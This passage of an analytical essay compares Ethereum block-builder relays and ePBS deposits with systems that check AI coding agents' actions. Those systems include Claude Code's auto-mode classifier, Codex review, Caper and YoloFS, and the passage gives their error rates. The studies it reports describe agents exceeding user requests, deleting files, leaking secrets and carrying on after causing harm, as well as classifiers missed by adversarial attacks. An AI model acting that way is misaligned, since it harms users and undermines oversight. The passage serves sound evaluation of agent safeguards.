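Relying on an agent's description of its action is like trusting a builder's claim that its own block is valid. Optimistic relays initially accept that claim, but they require a deposit from the builder and run each block soon afterwards to check it. An agent has no deposit to lose, and often nobody checks its description later.

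This can go wrong even if the agent is honest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI optimises its coding agent to complete the user's task, so the agent may treat a request for approval as another obstacle.

Anthropic found some evidence for this concern while building auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewing model got worse at catching overreach when engineers also gave it the agent's messages and the results of earlier actions. The engineers suspected that the longer record was harder to read and let the agent's framing influence the decision.

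An agent may also judge its own work poorly even when it has good evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called YoloFS on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged a file. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent which files had changed and let it undo the changes. The agent undid something in 66 runs and nothing in the other 36, of which 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when a separate model judged the effects before they became permanent. The two systems also differed in when the effects were judged, so the agent's poor judgement may not explain the whole gap.

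Some apparently separate checks still depend on the agent's account. Claude Code lets a user set a goal, and a second model decides whether the agent has reached it. But that model can't run commands or read files, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It can judge whether the agent has passed a set of tests, because the results appear in the conversation, but it can't properly judge a goal like "Finish the project", which the agent can meet just by claiming to have finished.

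### A classifier that reads the action

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without review, since users can inspect the edits later. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because files and web pages may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier has no record showing whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

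Anthropic has since given the classifier some context that doesn't come from the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier receives the user's file of standing instructions and, before a command that could destroy unsaved work, a report on whether any such work exists. It also receives information on whether a code repository is public.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives only a yes or no answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, a second stage processes the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

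When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user about the next action. If the user approves that action, auto mode resumes. The user can also approve a blocked action to retry it. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

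OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, also reads the agent's updates to the user and the results of earlier actions, but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. It also refused 90.3% of a set of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

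### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates for auto mode in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

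The second stage can only release actions that the first would have blocked, so it reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The second stage accounts for about three-fifths of the misses on the 52 real cases. With so few cases, the 17% miss rate is only about nine actions, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

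In August 2026, Anthropic reported results from an adversarial test set built by the safety company Apollo Research. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

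Apollo designed these artificial attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic says they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But ordinary overreach is a different problem, so the drop from 12% to 7% doesn't mean that the 17% from March has fallen too.

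Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison may overstate auto mode's safety advantage, because Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with.

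Auto mode did much worse in an independent test built around ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks that had a clear goal but left the permitted targets or acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

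### Running the command before approving it

Because a command's text may not reveal its effects, Wu and colleagues built Caper, which comes closer than auto mode to a relay's simulation.

Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, disconnects the workspace from the network and runs the command. It records changed files, attempts to connect to other machines and any reading of passwords or keys. A separate language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result of the trial run. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. Caper doesn't run an approved command again, so its effects can't change after the check.

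Wu and colleagues gave each of the 102 dangerous tasks a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had no report of the effects and 1.0% when it had one. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They used models from two companies other than Anthropic, one as the agent and the other as the classifier, so the 62.7% isn't a measurement of the product Anthropic sells.

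Caper suits actions that stay on one computer. It can't take back an email, and a tool may behave differently outside the trial. A language model still has to decide whether the user wanted the observed effects.

### A monitor that traces where data came from

For each step the agent takes, Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the operation, its exact arguments, the files or accounts involved, the observed effects and where the data came from.

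From these records it builds a history for every file. If the agent reads files *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and then writes a file *z*, the monitor applies the rule

origins(*z*) ⊇ origins(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ origins(*x*ₙ).

The new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it, even if the agent copied only part of a source. In the invoice example, report.csv inherits the raw invoice rows as an origin, whatever the agent names the file. When the agent asks to send it to the auditor, the monitor checks that history against the user's restriction to "summary totals only". Totals also come from raw rows, so the monitor has to consider how the agent produced the file as well as which data it used.

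The monitor then gives one of three verdicts. If the records are incomplete, the verdict is "unknown". If they are complete and the action would break the user's restrictions, it is "violation". Otherwise, it is "allowed". In the main tests, the system blocked actions with a verdict of "unknown" or "violation". Titan's relay handled missing information in the opposite way in November 2024, when it kept offering a builder's headers after its simulations had timed out.

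Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violations and 120 matching harmless actions. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of the harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two. It detected 95.0% of violations that were evident from the action itself and 86.2% of those that depended on earlier steps. The 120 violations were five variants each of 24 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 120 unrelated cases would.

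An agent based on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 hostile runs (43.3%) without the monitor and in six (5.0%) with it. The number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120. Results for a second small model were similar.

The monitor needed both the history of earlier steps and the user's restrictions. Without any record of earlier steps, it caught only 20.0% of the violations that depended on them. With the record but without the links between files, it caught 60.0%. Without the user's restrictions, it caught 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms.

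The monitor's main weakness is that it needs complete records. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of them, detection of these multi-step violations fell to 63.8%, and the agent completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks because the system blocked so many unknowns. An agent that uses dozens of websites and programs will probably leave similar gaps in its records.

### How these checkers compare with relays

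| | Relay | Agent's description | Auto mode's classifier | Hossain and colleagues' monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Usually separate from the builder | None | Separate model, same company | Separate records that the agent can't change |
| Access to content | Whole payload, if it runs the check | Whole action, but may omit parts | User's messages, actions and some context | Whatever the records cover |
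| Definite test | Yes | No | No | Only for clearly stated restrictions |
| Visible errors | Usually, to proposers | Seldom | Blocks, but not misses | Gaps in the records, but not misses |

Relays are not always independent of builders. A builder that runs its own relay saves time by cutting out the extra party and sometimes the simulation, according to the forum post *Builderelays*. In *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings*, BuilderNet cited possible conflicts of interest for its decision to send no more than 10% of its bids each week to relays whose operators also build blocks.

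Auto mode's classifier has a different problem with independence. By default it runs on Claude Sonnet 5, while the agent is usually another Claude model. Nothing obvious biases the classifier towards the agent, but models from one company may miss the same problems. Hossain and colleagues' monitor is less exposed to this risk because its checks don't call a language model.

Relays have better access to content because they can run the whole payload, but some choose not to. According to bloXroute's *mev relay for validators*, bloXroute doesn't simulate blocks from builders it trusts by default, but a validator can require simulation by adding a setting to the relay's address.

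Auto mode deliberately withholds some content from its classifier, so it needs a way to handle actions that depend on that content. For example, if a command would delete a folder named only in earlier results, which the classifier doesn't receive, the classifier blocks the command until the user names the folder or the agent writes the name out in full.

The most important difference is that a relay has a definite test, which is whether a payload follows Ethereum's rules. An agent's checker has to judge what the user wanted, which the user may never have said. Relays were also much less reliable when they promised something less definite, such as keeping out sandwich attacks.

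Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, showed how much a checker's decisions depend on what the user says. They ran Ji and colleagues' 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but didn't say whose, and the checker let the agent delete another person's. The three products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

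Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier actions, so the checkers could only guess at these rules. The checkers were also inconsistent. Given the same 24 forbidden actions three times, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

A more capable model didn't help Codex's checker, which missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with the stronger one. But when Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying which files or jobs the agent could change, the three checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer permitted actions. In 384 new runs with these rules stated, the agents attempted no forbidden actions.

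These results probably overstate both the problem and the remedy. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would forget some restrictions and state others badly.

A checker may also override a rule it has been given. In one of the runs with the rules stated, Codex's checker rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Most of its explanations mentioned that the effects were small or reversible. If a relay excused a small breach of Ethereum's rules, the attesters would still reject the block.

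According to the survey *SoK* (2025), proposers can usually see when a relay has failed them, and monitoring tools help them warn one another. But *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) points out that the protocol itself can't verify whether a relay has censored bids, failed to deliver or profited from private information.

Users notice auto mode's errors mainly when it is too strict. Claude Code notifies the user of most blocked actions and lists them, but a dangerous action that the classifier allows looks like any other approved action. The user may never discover the mistake, or may discover it only days later when a file turns out to be missing.

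This also limits what Anthropic can learn from real use. The 52 real cases in its March test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they include no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

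## What a bad payload or a bad action costs

Proposers can accept the risk of signing blind largely because a proposer that signs for an invalid payload loses only one slot's income, and nothing in the payload takes effect. A person who approves a bad agent action might lose anything from two minutes to an entire database, and the action usually takes effect before anyone else looks at it.

### When the network rejects a block

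If a payload contains a transaction that spends money the sender doesn't have, any node that reruns the payload detects the error, discards its calculation and ignores the block. Attesters vote for the previous block instead, and the next proposer builds on that one. No balance on the ledger changes, and the valid transactions in the rejected block can still go into a later one.

The proposer loses the builder's payment and the protocol's reward for proposing a block. It keeps its stake, because the protocol doesn't punish a validator for signing one invalid block. The Lighthouse manual's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes the danger as a missed proposal and mentions no known extra risk of penalties.

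The builder can't take anything more, because the signature gives it no power over the proposer's own ETH. So before signing, a proposer knows roughly how much it can lose.

### When many proposers fail at once

One empty slot delays some payments by 12 seconds, but a long run of them stops the ledger. A single malicious relay could cause such a run by outbidding every honest relay, collecting the proposers' signatures and publishing nothing. The attack would be free, according to Flashbots' *Understanding liveness risks from mev-boost*, because a relay that never publishes a block never has to pay for it. Flashbots argued that missed slots are the validators' own problem if 10% of validators are affected, but a problem for Ethereum if all of them are.

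An ordinary bug can also affect many proposers at once. In April 2023, Tsao, Potuz and colleagues (2023) found that Prysm, one of the programs validators run, left out a new field when it turned a signed blinded block back into a full one. Any block that should have had messages in that field became invalid. Every Prysm validator that used relays was at risk, and choosing a better relay wouldn't have helped.

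Lighthouse's circuit breaker guards against such runs of failures. Before requesting an outside block, Lighthouse checks whether too many slots in a row have been empty, whether too many of the last 32 slots were empty, and whether too much time has passed since the network last finalised a block (made it permanent). If any of these is true, the validator builds its own block. Operators can change the limits or turn the checks off.

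If the breaker's limits are low, a large validator could switch off everyone else's MEV-Boost by leaving its own slots empty on purpose, but if they are high, many slots may go empty before the breaker trips.

The breaker also protects the network better than it protects individual proposers. Suppose it trips after three empty slots in a row, and a share *s* of proposers use a faulty relay that always wins their auctions. The chance that the last three slots were all empty is *s*³, which is 1 in 1,000 if a tenth of proposers use the relay and 1 in 8 if half do. If all of them use it, the breaker trips after three slots.

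Under ePBS, Lighthouse will count blocks whose payloads never arrived, and will temporarily ignore builders that fail to deliver.

Claude Code's auto mode has a rough equivalent, since it goes back to asking the user after its classifier repeatedly stops actions. But it counts only the stopped actions, so it won't go back to asking the user because of harmful actions that the classifier lets through, however many there are.

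### Blocks that are valid but harmful

Attesters reject only blocks that break Ethereum's rules, and neither a sandwich attack nor leaving out someone's transaction breaks those rules. Relays don't protect users from these harms either. Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) list what a relay does for proposers, and nothing on the list protects the people whose transactions are in the block.

A proposer may even profit when a trader is harmed. In an invented example, a sandwich costs a trader 0.5 ETH, and competition forces the builder to pass on 0.4 ETH of this in its bid. The proposer's software will select this block over an otherwise identical one without the sandwich. Letting the proposer read the payload would help the trader only if the proposer were willing to give up the 0.4 ETH.

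Censorship usually delays a transaction. About one block in 15 doesn't come through a relay. If every builder refused a transaction but all of these blocks had room for it, the sender would wait about three minutes on average. That is a nuisance for someone paying a friend, but it could be expensive for someone who needs to sell before a price falls.

Most bad agent actions are also valid but unwanted. A command that deletes the wrong folder is valid, and a second computer that ran it would get the same result. Copying Ethereum's attesters would therefore do little for an agent's user unless the machines could also check the action against what the user wanted. Some of the harm may fall on other people, as with a sandwich attack. If a user lets an agent send raw invoice rows to an auditor, the suppliers lose their privacy too.

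### When a bad action takes effect

Agents that work on a user's computer normally have all the user's privileges. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Some agents had wiped whole drives. Where the reports gave enough detail, 40% of the losses were permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

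These percentages probably make agents look worse than they are, since few people complain publicly about a file they quickly restored. But they show that permanent losses happen.

Among flagged Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found severe, unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The strength of this evidence depends on how Anthropic chose and graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis.

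A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The other measured harm:

| Score | Harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible and company-wide, such as leaking all of a company's source code |

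The 6.3% and 2.4% are for harm of 7 or above, though manual sessions did worse at every level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't report how often its systems flagged each kind, so the order could reverse across all sessions. For example, if the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and one in 200 auto mode sessions, severe harm would have turned up in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 12 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, so comparing harm per action might favour auto mode more than comparing it per session. The data give little reason to think that manual approval prevents severe harm, but they don't establish that auto mode cuts it by more than half.

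### When approving blind is worth it

Let *p* be the probability that the unseen content is bad, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the cost of inspecting it and *g* any benefit that inspection would forfeit. If inspection would catch every problem, approving blind pays when

*p* × *L* < *c* + *g*.

A proposer can't inspect an outside payload, but it can build a block itself instead. Doing so costs almost nothing, but the proposer gives up the difference between the outside bid and the local block's value. Suppose the bid is 0.04 ETH, the local block is worth 0.01 ETH, and the protocol pays another 0.04 ETH for proposing either. A bad payload then costs the proposer 0.08 ETH, while building locally forfeits 0.03 ETH.

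The table compares this with two agent actions. In one, an agent sorts a folder of photographs that the user has backed up. In the other, it emails a confidential file to a client, and at worst the file goes to a competitor. All the figures are invented.

| | Signing a header | Sorting photographs | Emailing the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if bad (*L*) | 0.08 ETH | £10 | £20,000 |
| Cost of inspection (*c*) | 0 | £0.50 | £2.50 |
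| Benefit forfeited (*g*) | 0.03 ETH | 0 | 0 |
| Approving blind pays if *p* is below | 37.5% | 5% | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |

The proposer could sign blind even if a third of payloads were bad. In practice, proposers missed only about 0.2% of slots in late 2023 when a single relay had the payload. By contrast, the person emailing the file should check it unless mistakes are extremely rare.

Real inspection misses some bad actions. If it catches a share *d* of them, its benefit falls to *d* × *p* × *L*. Suppose one email in 2,000 is bad and approving blind loses an average of £10 per email. A perfect check that costs £2.50 would save the full £10. But a reader who caught only 13.6% of bad emails, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, would save just £1.36, less than the check costs. Skipping the check would still leave an average loss of £10, so the user would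 need a better check or some way to make the loss smaller.

The formula treats a small chance of ruin like any other average cost, but a firm that couldn't survive losing £20,000 should pay more than the average loss to avoid that risk. The formula also counts only the approver's own loss, so for a proposer it omits what the sandwiched trader loses.

Users seldom know *p* either, and hardly any could say whether an agent gets one email in 1,000 wrong or one in 8,000. They can often judge more easily whether they could undo the action.

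### Which actions people can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading from a database | Act without asking |
| Restorable | Putting back the earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
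| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or effort with no clear limit | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Not possible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without permission |

They used these classes to label 536 tools that agents can call, and put 115 (21.5%) in the irreversible class. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them using suggestions from an AI model, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a more serious class and six moved to a less serious one. The first draft may therefore overstate how recoverable the tools' actions are.

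Agents use the irreversible tools much less often than the others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents running on the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and often couldn't tell a real action from a test. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 250 calls will on average make two that are irreversible. If software could reliably identify those two, the user could read both carefully and skip the other 248.

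An action may look reversible when it isn't. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to put it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly points out that, in software, restoring a file on one's own computer doesn't withdraw a version that customers have already received.

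Undoing an agent's action can also erase work that other people did afterward. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and someone else edit it next, then restored a copy saved before either edit. In all eight trials, this removed both the agent's change and the other person's work. Merging the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

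A similar test on a database had a more worrying result. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both the table and the row. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have shown a perfect recovery.

Recovery can even depend on the user's browser. In the versions tested, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. A rule that labelled "close tab" as reversible would be wrong for some users.

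Ethereum's nodes avoid these problems because they reject an invalid payload before it takes effect and before anyone builds on it, so no later work is lost.

### Holding changes back for review

Software can imitate this by keeping an agent's changes separate until somebody has checked them. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the sandbox moves to the new state if a command succeeds and keeps the old one if it fails. This protects against commands that crash halfway, but not against commands that successfully delete the wrong folder. For those, the user depends on the sandbox's separate rules about what may run.

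The old state must also be complete. Many systems restore an agent's files but not its running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that those programs may still hold the contents of files that no longer exist on the disk.

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built, lets the agent undo its own changes, but only the user can commit them. The agent works on what looks like the normal file system, while YoloFS stores every change separately. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them.

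In a test of 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of these, a script copied a project's source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals, and Claude Code took this for normal behaviour. The originals could still be recovered because the user hadn't committed the deletion.

That protection works only if the user reads the list. People who approve nearly every permission prompt might approve this one too. But a single review at the end, like reviewing a plan, is probably easier to take seriously than dozens of interruptions.

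Wu and colleagues compared YoloFS with Caper, which checks a command's effects in a trial run, and YoloFS did worse. This may be partly because they apparently counted harm without a final review by a user. But they also tested both systems on 682 tasks that included leaks of passwords and other secrets, which a final review comes too late to prevent. Harm occurred in 21.2% of these tasks with YoloFS, 19.7% with no approval system and 6.7% with Caper. The first two figures are too close to tell apart, so YoloFS gave no measurable protection in this test.

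YoloFS can ask before an agent reads a sensitive file, but by default it lets the agent read anything inside the project, which may include passwords. Caper's trial run has no network connection, so a command can't send a password off the machine during the trial.

Judging effects early also helped agents finish their work. In the tests with hidden damage, agents safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 22.5% with YoloFS. Caper undoes only the offending command, so the agent can try another way. For example, after Caper blocked a database migration that also deleted three tables, the agent backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed.

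None of this works for long when an action is meant to reach someone else. A system can hold an email to a client for ten minutes in case the user changes their mind, but once it's sent, the system can't reject it.

### Repairing the damage afterwards

An agent may be able to help clean up after a harmful action that nobody stopped. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) tested this in 50 scenarios on a virtual computer where an agent had already caused harm, such as by exposing personal data or running malicious code. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered poorly by default, and its repairs were slow and sometimes unsafe.

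They then had the agent draft ten recovery plans and used a small model, trained on 1,130 human comparisons between pairs of plans, to choose one. Human judges were estimated to prefer the new version's results to the original's about 67% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but it measures only which repair people liked better, and both agents could have left most of the damage in place.

The tests also assumed that something had already detected the harm, but in Zhong and colleagues' reports, agents usually hadn't noticed any. People also disagreed about what makes a good repair. When two people compared the same plans, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some may want the quickest fix, while others may want to be sure the harm can't happen again.

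In one scenario, the agent posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It deleted the message, checked that only the accounting team still had access, posted the file in the right channel and told the people concerned about the mistake. It probably couldn't have done more, but anyone who had opened the spreadsheet before the message was deleted would still know what was in it.

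## Setting rules and penalties in place of inspection

ePBS will protect a proposer by making the builder pay from money it has already deposited, even if the payload never appears. The proposer will still know no more about the payload before signing than it does now. A deposit might similarly protect people who can't inspect an agent's action, or who inspect it badly. They might also rely on rules set before the agent starts, or on proof that content they haven't read has a particular property.

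### A bid backed by a deposit

A builder joins by depositing at least 1 ETH, according to the specification by D'Amato and colleagues. For each slot it wants, it signs a bid containing the payload's hash and the price. Its balance must cover the price and any earlier payments it still owes, with at least 1 ETH left over. A builder with 3 ETH that owes 0.5 ETH can therefore bid up to 1.5 ETH.

Proposers can announce their fee recipient and gas limit in advance, and Ethereum's public network will carry only bids that match. Builders today don't have to follow either setting.

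The proposer puts the bid it prefers into its own block, signs the block and publishes it without the payload. The rest follows a timetable:

| Seconds from the start of the slot | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposer publishes its block, including the builder's bid |
| 3 | Attesters vote on the proposer's block |
| 6 | Deadline for the builder to publish the payload |
| 9 | A committee of 512 validators votes on whether the payload arrived on time and its blobs are available |
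| 12 | The next proposer decides whether to build on the payload |
| 15 | The next slot's attesters vote on that decision |

The committee checks the builder's signature and the payload's hash but doesn't run the transactions. The next proposer has about six seconds to run them, and the other validators have about nine. If the payload breaks the rules, the next proposer builds on the block without the payload.

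A slot can end in three ways:

| Slot | What joins the chain | Does the builder pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The proposer's block and the payload | Yes |
| Empty | The proposer's block only | Yes, if attesters with at least 60% of the slot's stake voted for the block |
| Skipped | Nothing | No |

The 60% condition protects builders from proposers who publish late. A builder that sees a late block can keep its payload secret and owe nothing. The protocol also cancels payments to a proposer that loses stake for signing two blocks. Once a builder reveals a payload for the block at the head of the chain, no other payload can replace it in that slot, so the proposer can't unbundle it there as the thief did in April 2023.

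In the earlier example, a bad payload cost the proposer 0.08 ETH, half of it the builder's payment and half the protocol's reward. Under ePBS, a proposer that publishes on time keeps both, so it loses close to nothing from a bad payload. It therefore has almost no financial reason to avoid unreliable builders, even though the people whose transactions were in the payload still have to wait.

### Bans on builders that fail

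Validators' software can impose some of the missing penalties. After the upgrade, a validator running Lighthouse will ignore a builder's bids for at least 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes, if the builder owes payment for a payload it didn't reveal on time. The Lighthouse manual's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes a few exceptions, such as when the committee saw the payload and only that validator missed it.

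Lighthouse also bans a builder that reveals an invalid payload, no matter how few votes the proposer's block received. The builder signed both the payload and the bid that commits to it, so nobody else can be at fault. Fault was harder to assign in March 2024, when people blamed bloXroute's relay for missing blobs that it had in fact published.

If every validator's software applied such a ban, a builder that normally wins 54% of slots, as Titan did in the 2026 snapshot, would lose about 17 blocks, while one that wins a single slot a month would hardly be affected. A builder might also avoid the ban by registering several identities beforehand, each with its own deposit.

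### Payments the deposit doesn't cover

The most profitable slot for a proposer in the first half of 2026 paid 568 ETH. To offer that much under ePBS, a builder would need to have deposited at least 569 ETH before the opportunity arose. The specification lets builders promise payment by other means, but the protocol doesn't enforce those promises and its public network doesn't carry them.

Relays could stay in use by handling such bids. In one draft design, *Builder-API post ePBS for Off-Protocol Builders Design 2*, the proposer presents the block to the protocol as one it built itself, while a relay supplies the payload. The proposer again has to trust the relay to pay the stated amount, provide the right hashes and publish on time. The payment is a transaction inside the payload, as it is today, so the proposer gets nothing if the payload is never published.

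Speed may also keep these private channels in use. Liu and colleagues report that Titan expects builders to rarely use the public network for bids because it is much slower than contacting proposers directly. In *Ethereum MEV Extraction and Rewards Part 2*, contributors to the staking pool Lido assume that payments from deposits will be the default, with trusted bids for operators who ask for them.

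None of this has yet run with real money. Developers activated Glamsterdam on the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026 and have scheduled it for Hoodi, another test network, on 15 December. They had set no date for the main network by 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026). The security firm ChainSecurity had found that 24 of the 200 issues would require upgrading or moving existing programs on the chain.

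### The builder's option to withhold

A relay now publishes the payload as soon as it can after the proposer signs, which gives the builder no opportunity to back out. Under the new ePBS timetable, the builder publishes the payload itself several seconds after committing to it, and may decide in that time to withhold it.

Suppose a builder's payload includes its own purchase of a token on Ethereum, and it plans to sell the token at a higher price on an ordinary exchange. If the price falls in the seconds before it must release the payload, the builder can withhold the payload or its blobs, and the purchase never happens. The builder owes the proposer the bid whether or not it withholds anything.

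Let *v* be what the rest of the block earns the builder and *g* the gain or loss on its trade at the deadline. The builder does better to withhold when

*v* + *g* < 0.

If the block earns 0.03 ETH in fees and the trade has lost 0.05 ETH, withholding the payload saves the builder 0.02 ETH. Developers call this the free option problem, although an early note, *Free option problem*, pointed out that the option isn't quite free because the builder has paid its bid. Competition should push bids up to reflect the option's value. Higher bids compensate the proposer but don't help others whose transactions were in the payload.

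Mazorra, Öz and colleagues (2025) estimated how often builders would want to withhold in *The Free Option Problem of ePBS*. They analyzed 1.88 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025 that contained trades of this kind by 23 large firms, and used prices from the exchange Binance to value the trades eight seconds into each slot.

In one block by Titan, the builder and the trading firm had a combined profit of 0.058 ETH at the start of the slot. The price of ether then fell, and the block became unprofitable after about 3.5 seconds. By eight seconds the loss was 0.064 ETH. Titan couldn't withdraw the block under MEV-Boost, but could have done so under ePBS.

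Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82% of the blocks studied. The full set of blocks filled only about 60% of the slots in the period, so the share of all slots would be nearer 0.5%. That is still more than the 0.2% of slots that proposers missed in late 2023 when a single relay had the payload.

The average hides some very bad days. On 4 March 2025, when prices were moving sharply, withholding would have paid in 6.1% of blocks. Payloads would therefore go missing most often when people urgently needed to trade. The risk also depends on the builder's business:

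| Builder | Share of blocks | Share of block value from trades against outside exchanges | Blocks worth withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 29.04% | 14.9% | 0.66% |
| Beaverbuild | 49.19% | 19.1% | 0.75% |
| rsync, before September 2024 | 23.43% | 29.0% | 1.09% |
| rsync, afterwards | 5.55% | 56.3% | 3.22% |
| gigabuilder | Under 0.01% | 84.6% | 23.44% |

A large builder collects fees from many sources, and these usually outweigh a loss on one trade. A 6.4-minute ban would least hurt the small builders that are most tempted, but they win so few slots that this hardly matters.

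Mazorra and colleagues probably underestimated the problem in one respect, because builders with this option would make larger and riskier trades than those in the historical data. But some of the largest estimated losses came from firms whose own sales had moved the price on Binance.

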